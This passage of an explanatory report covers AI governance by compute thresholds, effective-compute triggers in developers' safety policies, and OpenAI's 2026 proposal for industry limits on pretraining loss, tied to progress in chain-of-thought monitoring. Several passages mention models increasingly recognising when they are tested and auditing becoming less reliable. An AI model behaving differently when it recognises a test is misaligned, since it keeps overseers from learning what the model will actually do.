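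Developers already have datasets large enough for this to matter. Training any model with more than about 46 billion parameters on the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3 would take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The exact losses in the table are uncertain. The formula underestimates the loss of heavily overtrained models, so the 8-billion-parameter model would probably do worse than predicted, making the mismatch larger.

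It may be reasonable for a compute threshold to cover an overtrained small model, because such a model is cheap to run and easy to copy, and both properties can increase the harm it does. The scaling laws provide a different reason for regulation, which is that more compute usually brings more capability.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Hooker made the fullest case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), written before her essay on the death of scaling. She called the thresholds "shortsighted" and thought they would probably fail to reduce risk. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that the rules depend on predicting what emerges at each scale better than anyone can. She pointed to small models that outperform larger ones and to methods that improve a model without much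 more training. She also noted that no model then in use was known to have exceeded the American threshold.

If governments kept thresholds anyway, Hooker wanted them to adjust the thresholds as the field changed, for example by covering a top percentile of each year's models, and to combine them with other indicators of risk. A moving threshold would keep up with better methods. However, a developer could not know before training whether its model would be in the top percentile, and the rule would cover the same share of models every year whether or not they were dangerous.

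Heim and Koessler (2024) defended the rules in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that regulators should not use it alone to decide what a developer must do. They wanted regulators to use it as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would trigger a notification and further tests, whose results would determine the safeguards. They considered compute better than the alternatives for this limited purpose because it correlates with capability and regulators can measure it early and verify it from outside. They too expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

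Much of Hooker's evidence therefore counts against a use of compute that Heim and Koessler do not defend. They disagree about the models a filter misses, since a model below the compute threshold may never reach the second stage. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because of this concern, objecting that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A filter is easier to defend if its purpose is to catch new abilities where they first appear, which has usually been in models with a great deal of compute. It works poorly for finding every dangerous model once methods that need less compute have spread.

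A fixed compute threshold becomes less strict as training methods improve. Patel and Han measured efficiency gains of almost 90% a year on tiny models. If the same rate applied at the frontier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 would match a run of very roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP three years earlier, when the US order appeared. Developers could then train much stronger models without reaching the threshold.

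Compute spent after pretraining is harder to regulate. Both the EU Act and SB 53 count fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), and SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot escape the rules by moving training to a later stage. But a small amount of later work can have a large effect. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated that most of the enhancements it studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant tasks, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform some tasks as well as one trained at the European threshold, while its official compute total barely changed.

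The computation a reasoning model uses to answer questions does not count as training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argued that rapid growth in this computation could derail governance based on training thresholds. It could also make downloadable models less worrying, because someone with a copy would need a lot of computing power to get the best results from it. This partly reverses the conclusion many people drew from LLaMA, since a model that fits on one processor is easy to possess but may still need thousands of processors for its most difficult work.

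### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

Several developers used effective compute in their own safety rules to try to correct for better methods. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute by tracking measures such as loss on a test set. The policy therefore included loss three years before OpenAI proposed an industry limit.

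| Developer | Original trigger for new tests | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (September 2023) | a fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months | in 2024, a fourfold increase or six months of later improvements; in February 2026, a rewrite built around regular risk reports |
| OpenAI (December 2023) | a twofold increase, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | in April 2025, tests for each new frontier model and for significant changes in capability or use |
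| Google DeepMind (May 2024) | a sixfold increase, or three months of progress in fine-tuning | in February 2025, regular tests without a fixed multiple |

The refitted Chinchilla exponent implies that a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss above the floor by about 22%. A developer could use a rule that triggers tests at a set multiple of effective compute to schedule them during a long training run, instead of waiting for the finished model. However, the rule depended on the assumption that a given multiple brings a manageable change in ability. Nobody had shown that two, four or six was the right multiple, and the three companies' choices suggest that they were guessing.

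All three companies have since stopped using a fixed multiple of effective compute as the main way to time their tests. Reasoning models probably contributed to the change, since a measure based on pretraining loss misses most of their gains, although the companies did not all give that reason. The early policies partly addressed this problem by also requiring tests after a set number of months, even if effective compute had not grown.

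### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on 22 November 2026, he also proposed that developers agree not to exceed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The industry would have to reach a concrete milestone before passing the first limit. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Further limits would follow in the same way. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

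Better pretraining has brought unforeseen abilities, so Pachocki argues that a list of tests may omit whichever ability appears next, whereas a falling loss is at least a sign that something new is likely. The benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were also largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, but OpenAI has used loss throughout.

His most urgent reason is that AI may soon speed up research on pretraining. He thinks a rapid series of discoveries like the recent one in mathematics is conceivable there as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep pace. He also expects models to recognise tests more often and current auditing methods to become less reliable. A new algorithm can lower loss without additional compute, so a limit based on loss would account for this kind of progress better than one based on FLOP. An employee of the testing organisation METR who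 writes as Tenobrus made the same comparison in a reaction collected by the newsletter thezvi, but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric.

OpenAI acknowledges four weaknesses in loss as a measure. Developers use different test data and training mixtures, loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about, it does not capture advances made outside pretraining, and nobody knows its lowest possible value.

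Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to tell how much more compute a developer could use before reaching a limit on loss. Suppose the first limit were 0.70, the upper end of the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent and unchanged methods, a developer with a loss of 0.76 would need about three times the compute to reach the limit if the floor is 0.40, 14 times if it is 0.60 and more than 80 times if it is 0.65. The developer would also have to stop before reaching the limit, so it would need a reliable forecast of its own loss before or during the training run.

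Microsoft's figure of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base shows that two companies can compare losses if they cooperate closely. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, placed the model in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But he called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test data a special case and suggested that future comparisons might need different data and a different unit, bits per byte:

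bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The formula divides the total surprise by the length of the original text in bytes instead of by the number of tokens. If a tokenizer splits 1,000 bytes of code into 250 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.91 scores 0.33 bits per byte. An equally good model whose tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens has a loss of 0.96 but the same score. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* already uses bits per byte to compare base models on code, question answering, science and mathematics.

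O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that loss varies with the tokenizer, the vocabulary and the data. Measuring loss in bits per byte largely solves the first two problems but not the third. If a limit were based only on code, a developer that trained heavily on code would reach it sooner than one with an equally capable model trained on less code, which would give developers an incentive to change their training mixture. Using several kinds of text would help, as would having an independent body keep the test data secret.

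O'Shei's other, more serious objection is that a model's loss doesn't show what it will do as an agent with access to other systems. He would rather test whether it completes dangerous tasks, respects its permissions and behaves safely in an isolated environment. Pachocki's proposal includes "other measurements", which could cover such tests. But the proposal would then rely heavily on them, because a developer could stay above the agreed loss and keep improving its model with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks loss misses "at least half the picture" for this reason but still considers it useful. At first, he would accept figures that can't be compared between companies, since the trend within one company's models is already informative.

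There is also no established link between a particular loss and a particular danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by writing that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This weakens any claim that a specific loss is safe, but it gives some support to a more modest policy in which developers stop at a chosen loss to look for unexpected abilities.

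Several people outside the industry welcomed the disclosure. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, urged Anthropic to release its own figures whether or not it favoured the metric.

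According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers to rely on capability tests, but he complains that it has not named a specific alternative. He suggests that it may be silent for a legal reason, because it recently sold shares to the public and securities rules restrict what it can announce until 14 December. On 30 November, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had separately decided to postpone a training run. A company can make that choice alone, but doing so sets no shared limit for the industry and gives outsiders no number to check.

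Sam Altman immediately endorsed Pachocki's essay. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he connected it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a commitment to develop safety standards that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* predicts more pressure from Congress for regulation after the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections.

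A week after the essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out a broader position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, and to have developers show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they described perplexity as OpenAI's closest approximation to a model's IQ and proposed using it alongside other evaluations. The conditions for passing the first threshold would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI says monitoring has become harder as models have improved. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.
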